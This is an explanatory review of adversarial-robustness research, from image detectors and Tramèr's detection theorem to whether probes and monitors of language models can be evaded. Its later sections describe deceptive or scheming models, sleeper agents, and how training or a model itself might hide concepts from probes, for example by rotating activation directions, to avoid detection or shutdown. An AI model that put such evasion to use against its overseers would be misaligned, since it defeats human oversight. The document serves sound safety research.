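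Much of the advice is about checking the attack. When an attack fails, either the defence is good or the attack is faulty, and the two look the same from outside. A properly working attack should, however, behave in predictable ways:

- An attack that takes many small steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step.
- Allowing more distortion should raise the success rate, and with unlimited distortion the attack should always succeed. Changing each pixel by up to half of its range is enough to turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guess at that point.
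- An attacker who can follow the gradient should do better than one who sees only the outputs, and random noise should not turn up adversarial examples that the calculated attack missed.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no further difference once the search has settled.

If one of these does not hold, the attack is probably faulty, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works. Even if they all hold, the attack may be too weak. Carlini and colleagues stress that their full checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some useless defences would probably satisfy every item, while Madry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not. They also counted only about one paper re-testing old defences for every ten proposing new ones, so a defence was often tested only by its inventors.

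### Planting a known weakness

The guidelines mention that researchers could try a new attack on a model built to be breakable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this idea into a standard test. They compare a claim of robustness to a mathematical theorem and the inventor's experiments to its proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without disproving the theorem, but the only accepted way to object to a defence had been to break it, which takes far more work.

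Their test takes a defended classifier, a test image and the distance ε within which the inventor claims robustness. It then goes through these steps:

1. Draw many random altered versions of the image that lie well inside the distance ε, and one or a few that lie exactly at ε.
2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and train a new last layer to tell the inner versions from those at the edge. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
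3. Run the inventor's attack on the resulting two-class classifier.

The new classifier is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, because a version of the image at the edge of the permitted distance gets a different label from the original. An attack that can't find one is too weak to support any claim about the real defence. To pass the test, Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to succeed on at least 95% of the images. They also run a random search with about the same number of tries, because the test would be worthless if random guessing could pass it.

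Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example must fool the classifier without being flagged by the detector. But the detector was built for a different task and may flag almost nothing here, so an attack that ignores it could pass. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find an adversarial example that the detector *does* flag. Only an attack that takes the detector into account can reliably pass both.

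Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, three of them detectors. In eleven cases the inventors' own attack failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, so for these the test mainly confirmed what people knew. The other two are better evidence that it is useful. One was a classifier by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of images. The cause was a programming error that changed the network's behaviour while the attack was running. With the error fixed and more steps allowed, the attack found the weakness every time, and it cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60% to 1% or less. (Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still handles correctly under the worst change allowed within the set distance.)

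The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues that reads the classifier's inner activations. They had tested it with an attack that ignored the detector, and that attack scored 26% on the regular version and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that fooled the classifier while keeping the activations close to those of an ordinary image. This attack scored 99% and reduced the detector's robust accuracy from the published 99% to below 12%.

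Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, Sen and colleagues used a working attack but applied it incorrectly. They pushed images away from the label the network had predicted instead of the true label, so the attack sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error because the planted classifier makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other evaluation, the planted weakness was too easy to find, and random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

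The test also erred in the opposite direction, failing four of the improved attacks even though they had broken the defences they targeted. A failed test therefore means that a better attack probably exists, but it doesn't indicate how good the defence is. Since all thirteen defences turned out much weaker than claimed, the study also doesn't show how the test would perform on a robust defence.

### Tramèr's theorem

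Better tests can show that a defence is weak, but they don't by themselves explain why so few strong ones appeared. Researchers increasingly attacked their own defences, yet Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen they examined in 2020. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a reason to expect this for detectors in particular.

Detection seems easier than classification because a classifier with a detector can reject an image instead of labeling it. Tramèr defines a classifier as robust on an image at distance ε if it correctly labels every altered version within that distance. A classifier with a detector is robust at the same distance if it accepts the original image and labels it correctly, and either flags or correctly labels every altered version. The requirement to accept the original rules out a detector that flags everything.

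The theorem is that a detector robust at distance ε can be used to build a classifier robust at distance ε/2. The classifier is correct on at least as many natural images as the detector, and robust on at least as many images at half the distance. It first runs the detector on the image it is given, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector flags it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. If there isn't one, the classifier guesses.

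To see why this works, let ε be 4, and suppose an attacker has moved an original image x by a distance of 2 to get x̂. If the detector flags x̂, the classifier searches everything within 2 of x̂. The original x lies within that range, and the detector accepts it, so the search is bound to find at least one accepted image. It may find a different one, x′, but that doesn't matter. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third:

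d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 2 + 2 = 4

So x′ is within 4 of the original. The detector is robust at that distance and accepted x′, so it must have labelled x′ correctly. The same is true of every accepted image the search could find.

Tramèr's formal proof shows that whenever the new classifier gets an altered image x̂ wrong, the detector has failed too. The classifier can go wrong in three ways. The detector may have accepted x̂ with a wrong label, or accepted a nearby image x′ with a wrong label, and both images lie within ε of the original. Or it may have flagged everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the original image, which is a false alarm. Each counts as a detector failure at distance ε, so the classifier can't fail on more images than the detector does.

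The same argument is familiar from error-correcting codes, which protect messages against noise. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits of 000, the result is invalid, and the receiver knows that an error has occurred. To repair the message, the receiver picks the nearest valid one. This correctly turns 010 back into 000 but wrongly turns 110 into 111, so the code can detect up to two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's analogy, original images are the valid messages and the attacker's changes are the noise.

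He also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector flags any image within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. This makes it robust but also causes false alarms, because it accepts a natural image only if the classifier gives the same label to every image within ε/2. If the classifier is robust on 79% of images, the detector is only guaranteed to accept and correctly label those 79%, even when nobody is attacking. Together, the two results make robust detection and robust classification the same problem, apart from the factor of two and the computation time.

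### What the published detectors implied

The theorem lets researchers check a detector's published figures without attacking it. Miller and colleagues had reported CIFAR-10 results for a detector that amount to a robust accuracy of at least 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9. If that is right, there is a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 75% at half that distance, 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 30% at 1.45. So either Miller and colleagues had made an unreported breakthrough in classification, or their detector was much weaker than it seemed.

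Tramèr did the same for 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than any known. Most of the papers gave no robust accuracy, so he often calculated a lower limit from the errors they reported. For example, Raghuram and colleagues' detector misclassified 5% of natural CIFAR-10 images, missed up to 19% of attacks at a distance of 4, and wrongly flagged up to 20% of natural images. Together, those errors affect at most 44% of images, so its robust accuracy is at least 56%. The best classifier had a robust accuracy of 10% at a distance of 2.

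The table gives some of his comparisons, including those for the detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues, the two whose claims were not implausible. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. L∞ distances are fractions of a pixel's full range.

| Detector and data | Distance ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε (at least) | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller (CIFAR-10) | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
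| Raghuram (CIFAR-10) | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel (ImageNet) | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Feinman (CIFAR-10) | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Yu (ImageNet) | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Roth (CIFAR-10) | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha (ImageNet) | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

The count of 12 includes some close calls. Feinman's and Yu's detectors have figures only slightly above those of the best classifiers, and a modest advance in classification would make those figures unremarkable. Tramèr also chose detectors whose papers gave enough figures for his analysis, and he treated results against fixed attacks as if they were results against the worst attack. Some of the inventors may not have meant to claim that much. So the count shows how the published figures look when someone relies on them for security, as a reader who needs a defence probably would.

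A plausible figure doesn't guarantee that a detector is robust either. Roth's detector passes Tramèr's check, but attackers broke it before Zimmermann and colleagues included it in their study.

Raghuram's detector also shows that adaptive testing isn't enough if the attack is poor. Its inventors used adaptive attacks and reported good results on MNIST at a distance of 8.9, well above the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. At that distance, an attacker could replace a 3 with a real image of an 8, which no detector could rightly flag as adversarial.

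Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison, because weak attacks can't inflate a proven figure. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector Tramèr considered, by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, reached 37% at an L∞ distance of 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at half that distance. At 16/255 the detector reached 32%, and the classifier reached 33% at 8/255. Both pairs are very close to what the theorem predicts. But there are only two, and Tramèr thinks the theorem is less informative for certified defences, because a slow method can certify more than a fast one by checking every possible change.

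### How much each explanation accounts for

Some detectors looked effective only because they were poorly tested. Six of the ten in Carlini and Wagner's study did much worse than originally reported even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. Tramèr's theorem is about the worst possible attack, so it can't explain these cases. Testing with a stronger standard attack or a second dataset would have exposed the problem.

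For attackers who know the defence, both explanations contribute. If Miller's detector performed as the theorem and the best classifiers of the time suggest, its robust accuracy at a distortion of 2.9 would be around 30%. At least 45 of the 75 percentage points would then be due to weak attacks in the test, and a determined attacker might well remove the rest. Perfect testing would have lowered the reported figure to 30% or less, but it would not have produced a good detector. Researchers had turned to detection because they couldn't get classifiers to label adversarial examples correctly, and the theorem shows that detection gains them at most a factor of two in distortion.

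The evidence that robust classification is hard comes from years of failed attempts, not from the theorem. Tramèr accepts that human vision probably proves a robust classifier can exist. If someone finds one, the theorem implies that a robust detector would follow from it.

### The limits of the theorem

The classifier in the theorem would be too slow to build and test, because searching every image within ε/2 is intractable when the detector is a neural network. A sceptic could therefore accept that Miller's detector implies an excellent but impractical classifier without finding that surprising. Tramèr replies that progress on robust classifiers seems to be limited by data, not computing power. Adversarial training already gets every CIFAR-10 *training* image right under attack, but fails on new ones. For one artificial task, Schmidt and colleagues proved that a robust classifier needs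 more examples than an ordinary one, however much computation it uses. The slow classifier would need only the examples used to build the detector, so its existence would still be surprising.

That reply is reasonable for image classifiers but may not hold for systems that generate text. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) studied generative tasks, in which one input can have many valid answers, in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* They constructed tasks where a defender who computes more after seeing the input provably does better than any defender who commits to a fixed model in advance. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and the tasks are artificial, but Gluch and colleagues point to experiments in which reasoning models became more robust when given more computation per query.

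The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as the usual measures of distortion do. Patch size doesn't obey it, so the theorem doesn't apply to patch attacks. If an attacker pastes a small patch in one corner of an image and another in the opposite corner, each change is small, but no single small patch covers both.

Tramèr's definition also favors detectors because it doesn't penalize them for flagging an altered image. In practice, somebody has to deal with each alarm, and an attacker may want to cause many of them. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) introduces a measure that penalizes the defender for rejecting an altered image, by an amount that depends on how far the image is from the original. Such a measure can only reduce the advantage of being allowed to reject images.

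The detector in the theorem stays fixed while the attacker works. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, studied defenders who can adjust their model to the incoming, unlabelled images before answering. They proved that a defender who can also reject images can tolerate three times as much distortion as one who can only adjust the model, although their procedure may fail to find a suitable model. In experiments on CIFAR-10, their method reached a robust accuracy of 73.9% at 8/255, which they compare with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier. This comparison slightly favours their method because only theirs can reject images. By Tramèr's theorem, the fairer comparison is with a classifier at 4/255, where the best one reached 79%. But their method runs at a practical speed, unlike the detector that Tramèr derives from a classifier.

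Suppose someone trains a language model with a penalty for being flagged by a probe. Even if the prompts stay the same, training changes the model's weights, and with them the activations the probe reads and the answers the model gives. Tramèr's proof starts from an input whose correct label is known and relies on that label staying correct for nearby inputs, as when a slightly altered image of a panda still shows a panda. A model after training has no such fixed label. If the probe stops flagging its answers, the model may have learned to evade the probe, or it may have become honest, in which case the probe is correct not to flag them.

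The theorem holds for any proper distance, including one between two sets of weights or activations, but applying it there wouldn't help much. Training isn't limited to small distances, and even a small change to the weights can turn an honest answer into a dishonest one. Under the theorem, a detector also loses the advantage of declining to answer, but a probe for deception never had that advantage because it already classifies its inputs as "deceptive" or "honest". Experiments on models in training are needed to find out how hard it is to evade such a probe by changing the model's weights.

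## The case that monitors of AI will fail in the same way

Several writers on AI safety expect that training a language model against a probe will mostly produce a model that evades the probe. Some also expect a capable enough model to manage this without any such training. Their reasons fit together into one argument, although none of them sets it out in exactly this form:

1. A probe is a classifier that learned from examples, so it has blind spots, meaning cases of the behaviour it should flag but scores as harmless.
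2. Enough pressure to avoid being flagged will find those blind spots.
3. A capable model, or the process that trains it, can supply that pressure.
4. A monitor will therefore fail when it matters most, on a capable model that has something to hide.

The failed image detectors are good evidence that learned detectors have blind spots and that a determined search finds them. But researchers deliberately broke each of those detectors, so the failures are little evidence that a model or its training would carry out such a search. Even the AI agents in AutoAdvExBench attacked defences only because researchers told them to.

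### Whether probes have blind spots

Adam Gleave, of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that blind spots are normal in machine learning. His best guess is that a moderately resourced attacker can exploit any current system that does a non-trivial task, and he knows of none that has withstood a well-resourced attack. Most plans for making AI safe rely on other models or tools to train or check the main system. Gleave calls these helpers and expects them to be just as exploitable.

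Gleave uses KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, to argue that greater skill alone may not remove the kind of blind spots found in the image classifiers of 2017. He and his colleagues trained an opponent to exploit it, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Letting KataGo look further ahead defeated the first form of this attack. A later form still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions, although about 2,000 are enough to make it strongly superhuman. The team had picked Go because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Gleave grants that the result may not carry over to other tasks.

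Other evidence comes from testing probes when no attacker is trying to evade them. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested probes for detecting these injections on six open models. In the usual test, the probes had an AUROC between 0.97 and 1.00. But a simple classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, with no data from inside the model, reached 0.91 to 0.98. In the usual data, injections arrive at predictable moments and make the text longer, so a classifier can do well without recognizing an injection.

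Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection. The probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an injection. The probes had partly learned an accidental feature of the dataset, a mistake similar to Hendrycks and Gimpel's with the blank borders of MNIST.

These errors are false alarms, but the argument is about missed attacks. Kale and Vishwanath found some of those too. They trained new probes on examples that included both kinds of harmless case, and the two false-alarm rates fell to 17% and 11%. But in applications that were not in the new probes' training data, the new probes caught only 58% of injections written as plain text, compared with 95% for the old probes. Lowering the alarm threshold should recover some of the missed detections, because the new probes were better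 at ranking these attacks above the matching harmless cases.

Other shifts also cause problems for probes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), ordinary typos disturb the activations that probes read even when the model still understands what the user wants.

So probes do have blind spots, but a blind spot helps a deceptive model only if the model can still deceive while its activations are in it. Someone who alters a photograph only needs the classifier to give a wrong answer, whereas a model that hides a plan from a probe still has to use those activations to carry out the plan. The research on image attacks doesn't show that a model can do this, so the argument rests on the assumption that it can.

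### How much pressure is enough

The best-supported part of the argument is that pressure on a detector exposes its blind spots. Attackers who knew how the image detectors worked got past nearly all of them, often with changes people could not see. Kale and Vishwanath, reviewing earlier work on probes, cite a finding that an attacker who knows about a probe can evade it. Kramár and colleagues, who build probes for a widely used product, write that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

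In those cases the attacker is a user who controls the model's input. When the model itself is the attacker, Gleave expects the danger to grow with the model's computing power, its knowledge of the helper and its incentive to fool the helper. Partial knowledge of the helper may be enough to fool it. When his team tried their KataGo attack unchanged on two other strong Go programs, it won about 3% of games, a low rate but better than human professionals manage. A Go player on the team then adapted the strategy by hand and, after a few games of trial and error, was frequently beating one of those programs.

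Carlini's attack on AmI also worked because the attacker could keep trying, even though nearly every attempt failed. Gleave points out that developers may give a model repeated attempts without meaning to. A company that has spent a fortune on a model is unlikely to abandon it after one failed check, so it will adjust the training and check again. To take an invented figure, suppose a model with a serious flaw has a 10% chance of passing each check by a monitor, and the developer checks it up to ten times, retraining after each failure without removing the flaw. If the checks are independent, the chance that some version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even if no version has any information about the monitor.

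The record of broken defences does not prove that the next one will break. Gleave himself brings up cryptography, where attackers long defeated one cipher after another. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, still appears secure in practice. He gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve the robustness problem before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, 45% that they will solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never will. By "solve" he means only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. These are subjective guesses from early 2023, but they imply an 80% chance that monitors will still be exploitable when people first need them for such systems.

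### Training as the attacker

The best-known warning against training on a monitor's readings comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In "The Most Forbidden Technique" (March 2025), which Steven Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Mowshowitz tells developers to train a model only on its final output, never on what an interpretability tool reveals about how the model arrived there. Developers rely on the tool to detect misbehavior, and he argues that a model trained on its readings will learn to defeat it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2022, writing that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some that are merely harder to detect. Byrnes accepts this for language models trained in the straightforward way, but he defends a different arrangement.

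Penalising a model when a monitor flags it can reward the model for evading the monitor. Suppose a model earns 10 points for passing a programming test by cheating and 6 for an honest attempt. The developer adds a detector penalty, which deducts 5 points from the training reward whenever the monitor flags the model. Cheating that the monitor flags now earns 5, less than an honest attempt, but cheating that it misses still earns 10. If the model ever cheats undetected during training, the reward favours that over both other options, even if the model has no desire to deceive anyone.

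In a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes how a linear probe could come to miss a concept that a model still uses. He imagines a model with three activations that represents "cat" as (0.8, 0, 0.35). A probe with those same numbers as its weights multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, which gives about 0.76 whenever the model is processing something about cats. Suppose developers penalize high probe scores during training, but thinking about cats helps the model earn reward. Training can then move the concept to another direction, such as (−0.35, 0, 0.8), and adjust the later layers to read it from there. The probe's score becomes −0.28 + 0.28 = 0, and the model processes the concept as well as before. Training could also spread the concept over several directions, so that each carries only a weak signal for the probe.

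Alexander thinks that a finished model cannot relocate a concept so easily, but he still expects it to avoid the penalty by relying on related concepts that the probe doesn't cover. A developer can penalize those too, but each new penalty damages other things the model needs. He suspects that the model will probably be useless for its original purpose by the time its use of the concept has fallen by 90%.

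This is a thought experiment, and Alexander reports no test of it. Its simplest version assumes that the probe stays fixed while the model changes. That assumption matters because *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models quickly evaded fixed probes but behaved better when the researchers kept refitting the probes during training.

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger calls a tool robust to training if it keeps giving correct answers after developers have trained a model on its output. In his example, developers penalize a model for caring about gold coins until the tool no longer detects that interest. If the tool is robust, the model should really have stopped caring about gold coins, rather than still caring in a way the tool can't detect. Hubinger judged at the time that there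 had been essentially no progress towards such tools, even for understanding single parts of a model.

Leaving detector penalties out of training may not be enough, because developers can still apply the same pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes one such case. The chain of thought (CoT) is text in which a model reasons before it answers, so the case isn't direct evidence about probes, but it is evidence that a developer can train against something it meant to leave alone. Gleave describes a more gradual form of this pressure. If a monitor's readings help a company decide which training runs to stop or which settings to change, the company is selecting for models that get good readings.

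### The model as the attacker

Hubinger distinguishes between pressure from training and pressure from a deceptive model, one that looks well-behaved because it is deliberately playing along with its training. He thinks the deceptive model is harder to guard against, because training works by small local steps that researchers might learn to follow, while the model could plan as well as a person or better. He expects it to find simple ways of thinking that evade the tools, even if it doesn't know how its activations encode its thoughts.

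He compares this to people and lie detectors. He guesses that people could learn to fool any lie detector that present-day neuroscience can build, perhaps just by reasoning about how it works. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Researchers can read a model's activations far more completely than they can read a brain, but a model may have more control over its own thinking than a person does. He also argues that training could be more dangerous than the model's own attempts to fool a monitor, partly because training changes the model's internals directly, which the model cannot do, and usually has much more computation to work with.

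Gleave is less worried about monitors than this argument requires. He rates five approaches to AI safety by how likely the main system is to exploit the helper. He rates methods in which the helper supplies the training signal as high risk, and transparency tools and other means of auditing a model as low to medium risk. A model has no direct incentive to fool a tool that plays no part in its training, may have little information about the tool, and cannot practise against it. It also has at best indirect control over its own weights. Gleave adds that once such a tool does supply a training signal, the optimization process will in effect search for ways to exploit it, regardless of what the model itself does.

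The claim that a model could defeat a probe on its own initiative therefore rests mostly on judgement. AutoAdvExBench shows that AI agents are getting better at breaking detectors when they have the code and can run experiments. For a model to change its own activations to evade a probe in the middle of a task is a different skill, and the image attacks provide very little evidence about it.

### Failing when it matters most

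Hubinger's most troubling point is about a tool that would read honest models correctly but fail on models that are trying to evade it. Developers couldn't trust a clean result from such a tool unless they already knew which kind of model they had, which is what they were using the tool to find out. Good results on ordinary models don't solve this problem, just as a detector's high detection rate against attackers who didn't know about it was almost no evidence that it would catch attackers who did.

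Training against a monitor also costs developers an independent check. A held-out monitor can test the result of training because it was not used in that training. Once developers have trained on its readings, a low score may mean that the behaviour is gone or only that the monitor no longer detects it, and they would need some other check to find out which. This part of Mowshowitz's warning is hard to dispute, and it holds even if the training did work.

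His outright ban is harder to defend, because the balance between hiding and improving will vary from case to case. It depends on whether the feature that the monitor reads withstands optimization better than the misbehaviour does. In the programming example, cheating that the probe missed earned 10 points because hiding it didn't lower the score. Suppose instead that the model needs the monitored feature to cheat well, and that disguising the feature loses 5 points through failed attempts. Hidden cheating then earns 5 points and honesty earns 6, so the same penalty makes the model honest.

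Image attackers had to distort their images more to evade detectors, whereas a model evading a monitor would lose some of its ability. How much it loses should depend on what it is hiding. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so the pressure to keep that behaviour would be strong, and training can probably change the feature a linear probe reads with little loss of ability. Training against that probe therefore seems unlikely to remove the behaviour. It is more likely to work on a minor bad habit that a developer catches early in training, using a monitor tied to something the model needs to reason well.

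Hubinger suggests a related approach to deceptive models, which is to check for a precondition of deception instead of deception itself. For example, a model that plans only a short way ahead may be unable to fake cooperation with its training for the sake of a distant goal. The check is useful only if deception really requires the precondition, and Hubinger notes that it might not require a long planning horizon, since a model with a short one could cooperate with later versions of itself. Similarly, anyone who wants to train against a monitor should be able to explain beforehand why disguising the feature will be harder for the model than giving up the behaviour, and a probe's high AUROC does not explain this.

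## The case that the image precedent does not settle it

Even if probes have blind spots, the image detectors' record may not predict how probes will fare. The researchers who broke those detectors had a copy of each one and could test attacks on it for as long as they liked. A deployed language model normally can't do this with its monitor. The model's developer also owns its weights and can replace the monitor without telling the model.

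| | Attacker on an image detector | Overseen model during a task |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Calculates how each pixel affects the detector's output | Has no gradient through the monitor |
| Practice | Tries offline, without limit | Normally can't run the monitor or see its scores |
| Success | Needs one image to get through, and chooses which | Must stay undetected at every step, on tasks that others set |
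| Control | Sets every pixel | Writes its output, and has at most indirect control of its activations |
| What evasion must preserve | The look of the picture | The ability to carry out the hidden plan |
| Defender's options | Has published a detector that stays fixed | Can refit the monitor, keep it private and add others |

Training on the monitor's scores can give the model some of the advantages it lacks compared with the image attacker, because it in effect allows repeated attempts, with feedback, at evading the monitor. A user who tries to get a harmful request past a probe is also more like the image attacker than the model is, though words are harder to adjust finely than pixels.

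A model that must stay undetected at every step of a plan is easier to catch only if the monitor's misses are fairly independent. Suppose a plan takes five steps and the monitor misses half of all bad steps. If the misses are independent, the plan goes unnoticed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If a blind spot that hides one step hides all five, the plan goes unnoticed half the time. A model that runs in thousands of copies also gets many chances, and for a sufficiently harmful plan, one success may be enough.

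### Gradients and rewards

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, lists several ways to use a model's internals in training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Two of them differ in whether training gets a gradient through the probe. A developer can add the probe's score, p(h), to the loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Or the developer can subtract the score from the reward for a finished answer:

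loss = task loss + λ · p(h)

reward = task reward − λ · p(h)

Here h is the model's activations and λ sets the size of the penalty. When the score is in the loss, training calculates how to change each activation to lower the score. An image attacker does the same calculation with pixels. When the score is in the reward, training uses it only as a number that helps make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward ones less likely. It doesn't calculate how different activations could have produced the same answer. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that such a penalty rewards changes in what the model does, but not in how it encodes what it does.

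*No, detached linear probes won't save us* (2026) objects that reinforcement learning is meant to optimise things that have no usable gradient. Even if only one sampled answer in 10,000 contains a lie that the probe misses, a long training run could find and reinforce such answers. The post also dismisses the encouraging experiments as too short to rule this out.

A commenter replies with an example from linear algebra. If you multiply every weight matrix that writes to the model's main stream of activations by some invertible matrix, and every matrix that reads from the stream by the inverse, the model gives the same answers but a fixed probe receives different numbers. Reinforcement learning doesn't push towards this change, because the change makes no answer more or less likely.

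The reply and the objection are compatible. A penalty in the reward doesn't directly push the model to change its representations, but it does reinforce any lie that the probe misses, whatever the reason. Removing the gradient through the probe therefore removes the easiest way for training to produce evasion, but a slower way remains. A commenter on Nanda's post suspects that the slower way is worse, because behaviour that evades one probe this way may evade others too, whereas training with a gradient through a single probe mostly makes only that probe unreliable.

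Nanda replies that reward models, which score a model's answers in ordinary training, are basically probes on a last layer, and that using them hasn't visibly harmed interpretability. The comparison is loose because a reward model usually reads its own activations, and the model being trained can affect those only through the text it writes.

### Private monitors and knowledgeable attackers

Some security researchers think the image literature overestimated attackers. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that, for many deployed systems, it is unrealistic to assume attackers have perfect knowledge and unlimited queries, and that reviewers who insist on these assumptions have discouraged useful defences.

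Their main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who somehow has the detector's parameters. Even in the version with partial knowledge, the attacker must know about roughly 24,700 record accesses in a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Hospital IT staff might have the necessary access, but they could probably bypass the detector.

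Eykholt and colleagues also measured how easily a search for an adversarial example can be detected. Without query monitoring, two standard attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers succeeded in all 100 trials. The researchers then added a monitor that stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when a new one is too similar. Against a classifier with adversarial training, the attack that follows the gradient succeeded in only 7 trials, and the monitor usually caught it in its second round. The same monitor raised no false alarms on three ordinary test sets, the largest containing 117,577 photographs.

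An attacker who mixed in harmless queries did better, succeeding in 25 trials with 35 harmless rounds between attempts. Eykholt and colleagues report almost complete success with more than 35. But the attacker has to guess how much history the monitor keeps, and guessing too low sets off the alarm.

An overseer can keep a probe's scores more secret than the owner of a public classifier can, because nobody outside needs to see them. The usual reply is that a defence should survive disclosure, as Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in the 19th century when he held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. Secrets also leak. Eykholt and colleagues describe how the email-security company Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the messages it scanned, which let researchers train a copy of the model and use it to evade the original.

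Kerckhoffs's rule allows a secret key, and a private probe's weights might serve as one, since the overseer can fit a new probe if the old one leaks. But a new key is useful only if knowing the old one doesn't help the attacker. Most images that got past Carlini and Wagner's substitute for Metzen's detector also got past the real one. If probes for the same concept miss the same inputs that often, keeping one private mainly slows an attacker down. That is still useful when somebody investigates alarms, but it's a poor reason to trust a monitor whose type and training method are public.

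### Owning the weights

An overseer can compare a model before and after training, but someone checking a stranger's photograph has no earlier version to compare it with. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that further training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. This result helps anyone checking whether a model has secretly had narrow training. It is weaker evidence that a comparison would reveal a habit picked up during broad training, when many other changes happen at once.

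The overseer can also refit a probe when the model's encoding changes. Nanda has doubts about doing this repeatedly during training, for example every 100 steps, because it may produce a model whose representations are hard for any probe to read. If the probe stays frozen, he expects a developer could probably train a working replacement afterwards. He acknowledges that refitting would probably make the training more effective, which fits the report mentioned earlier that models evaded fixed probes but behaved better when researchers kept refitting them.

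A commenter asks why a model that has changed its representations once, in a way a new probe could still read, would be more likely to make them unreadable the next time. Nanda replies that repeatedly refitting the probe puts far more pressure on readability itself. Neither offers data. If Nanda is right, the overseer's ability to refit is most valuable when used rarely, and the advantage in the table is smaller than it appears.

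### The cost of hiding a plan

The most interesting difference is that a model has to use the information it hides. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* gives the basic idea, which is that a deceptive model may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception. The argument has four steps:

1. To carry out a hidden plan, a model must keep track of certain things, such as what is true, what its overseer believes and what it has to say to keep the overseer believing it.
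2. It computes these things in its activations, and its later layers need them in a usable form.
3. A good enough monitor can learn to read whatever the later layers can use.
4. A model can therefore hide its plan from every such monitor only by making the plan harder for itself to use, which lowers its chance of success.

The image attackers paid no such price, only some additional distortion.

But nobody has established that a model must represent a plan in a readable form, and the argument fails at the third step for a fixed linear probe. The model in the matrix example evades such a probe without losing any ability. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues that training would do something similar if the probe's score were in the loss, since rotating one representation is much easier than rebuilding the large circuits behind a behaviour. Hiding a plan can reduce the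 model's ability only if the monitor keeps up with changes in the model's representations or reads them in many ways at once.

The first step is also open to doubt. Smith and Chughtai (2025) ask whether a sleeper agent is strategically deceptive or just has a conditioned reflex to its trigger. A reflex needs no plan, so a probe could catch a sleeper agent without detecting one. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-play. Smith and Chughtai, in their later paper, also ask whether a model that plays a deceptive character on request has any deceptive intent.

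*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises a more basic difficulty. Calling a system deceptive means attributing beliefs and desires to it, but interpretability research has mostly described the algorithms a network runs. The same deceptive intention might correspond to many different computations, so a probe might have no single pattern to learn.

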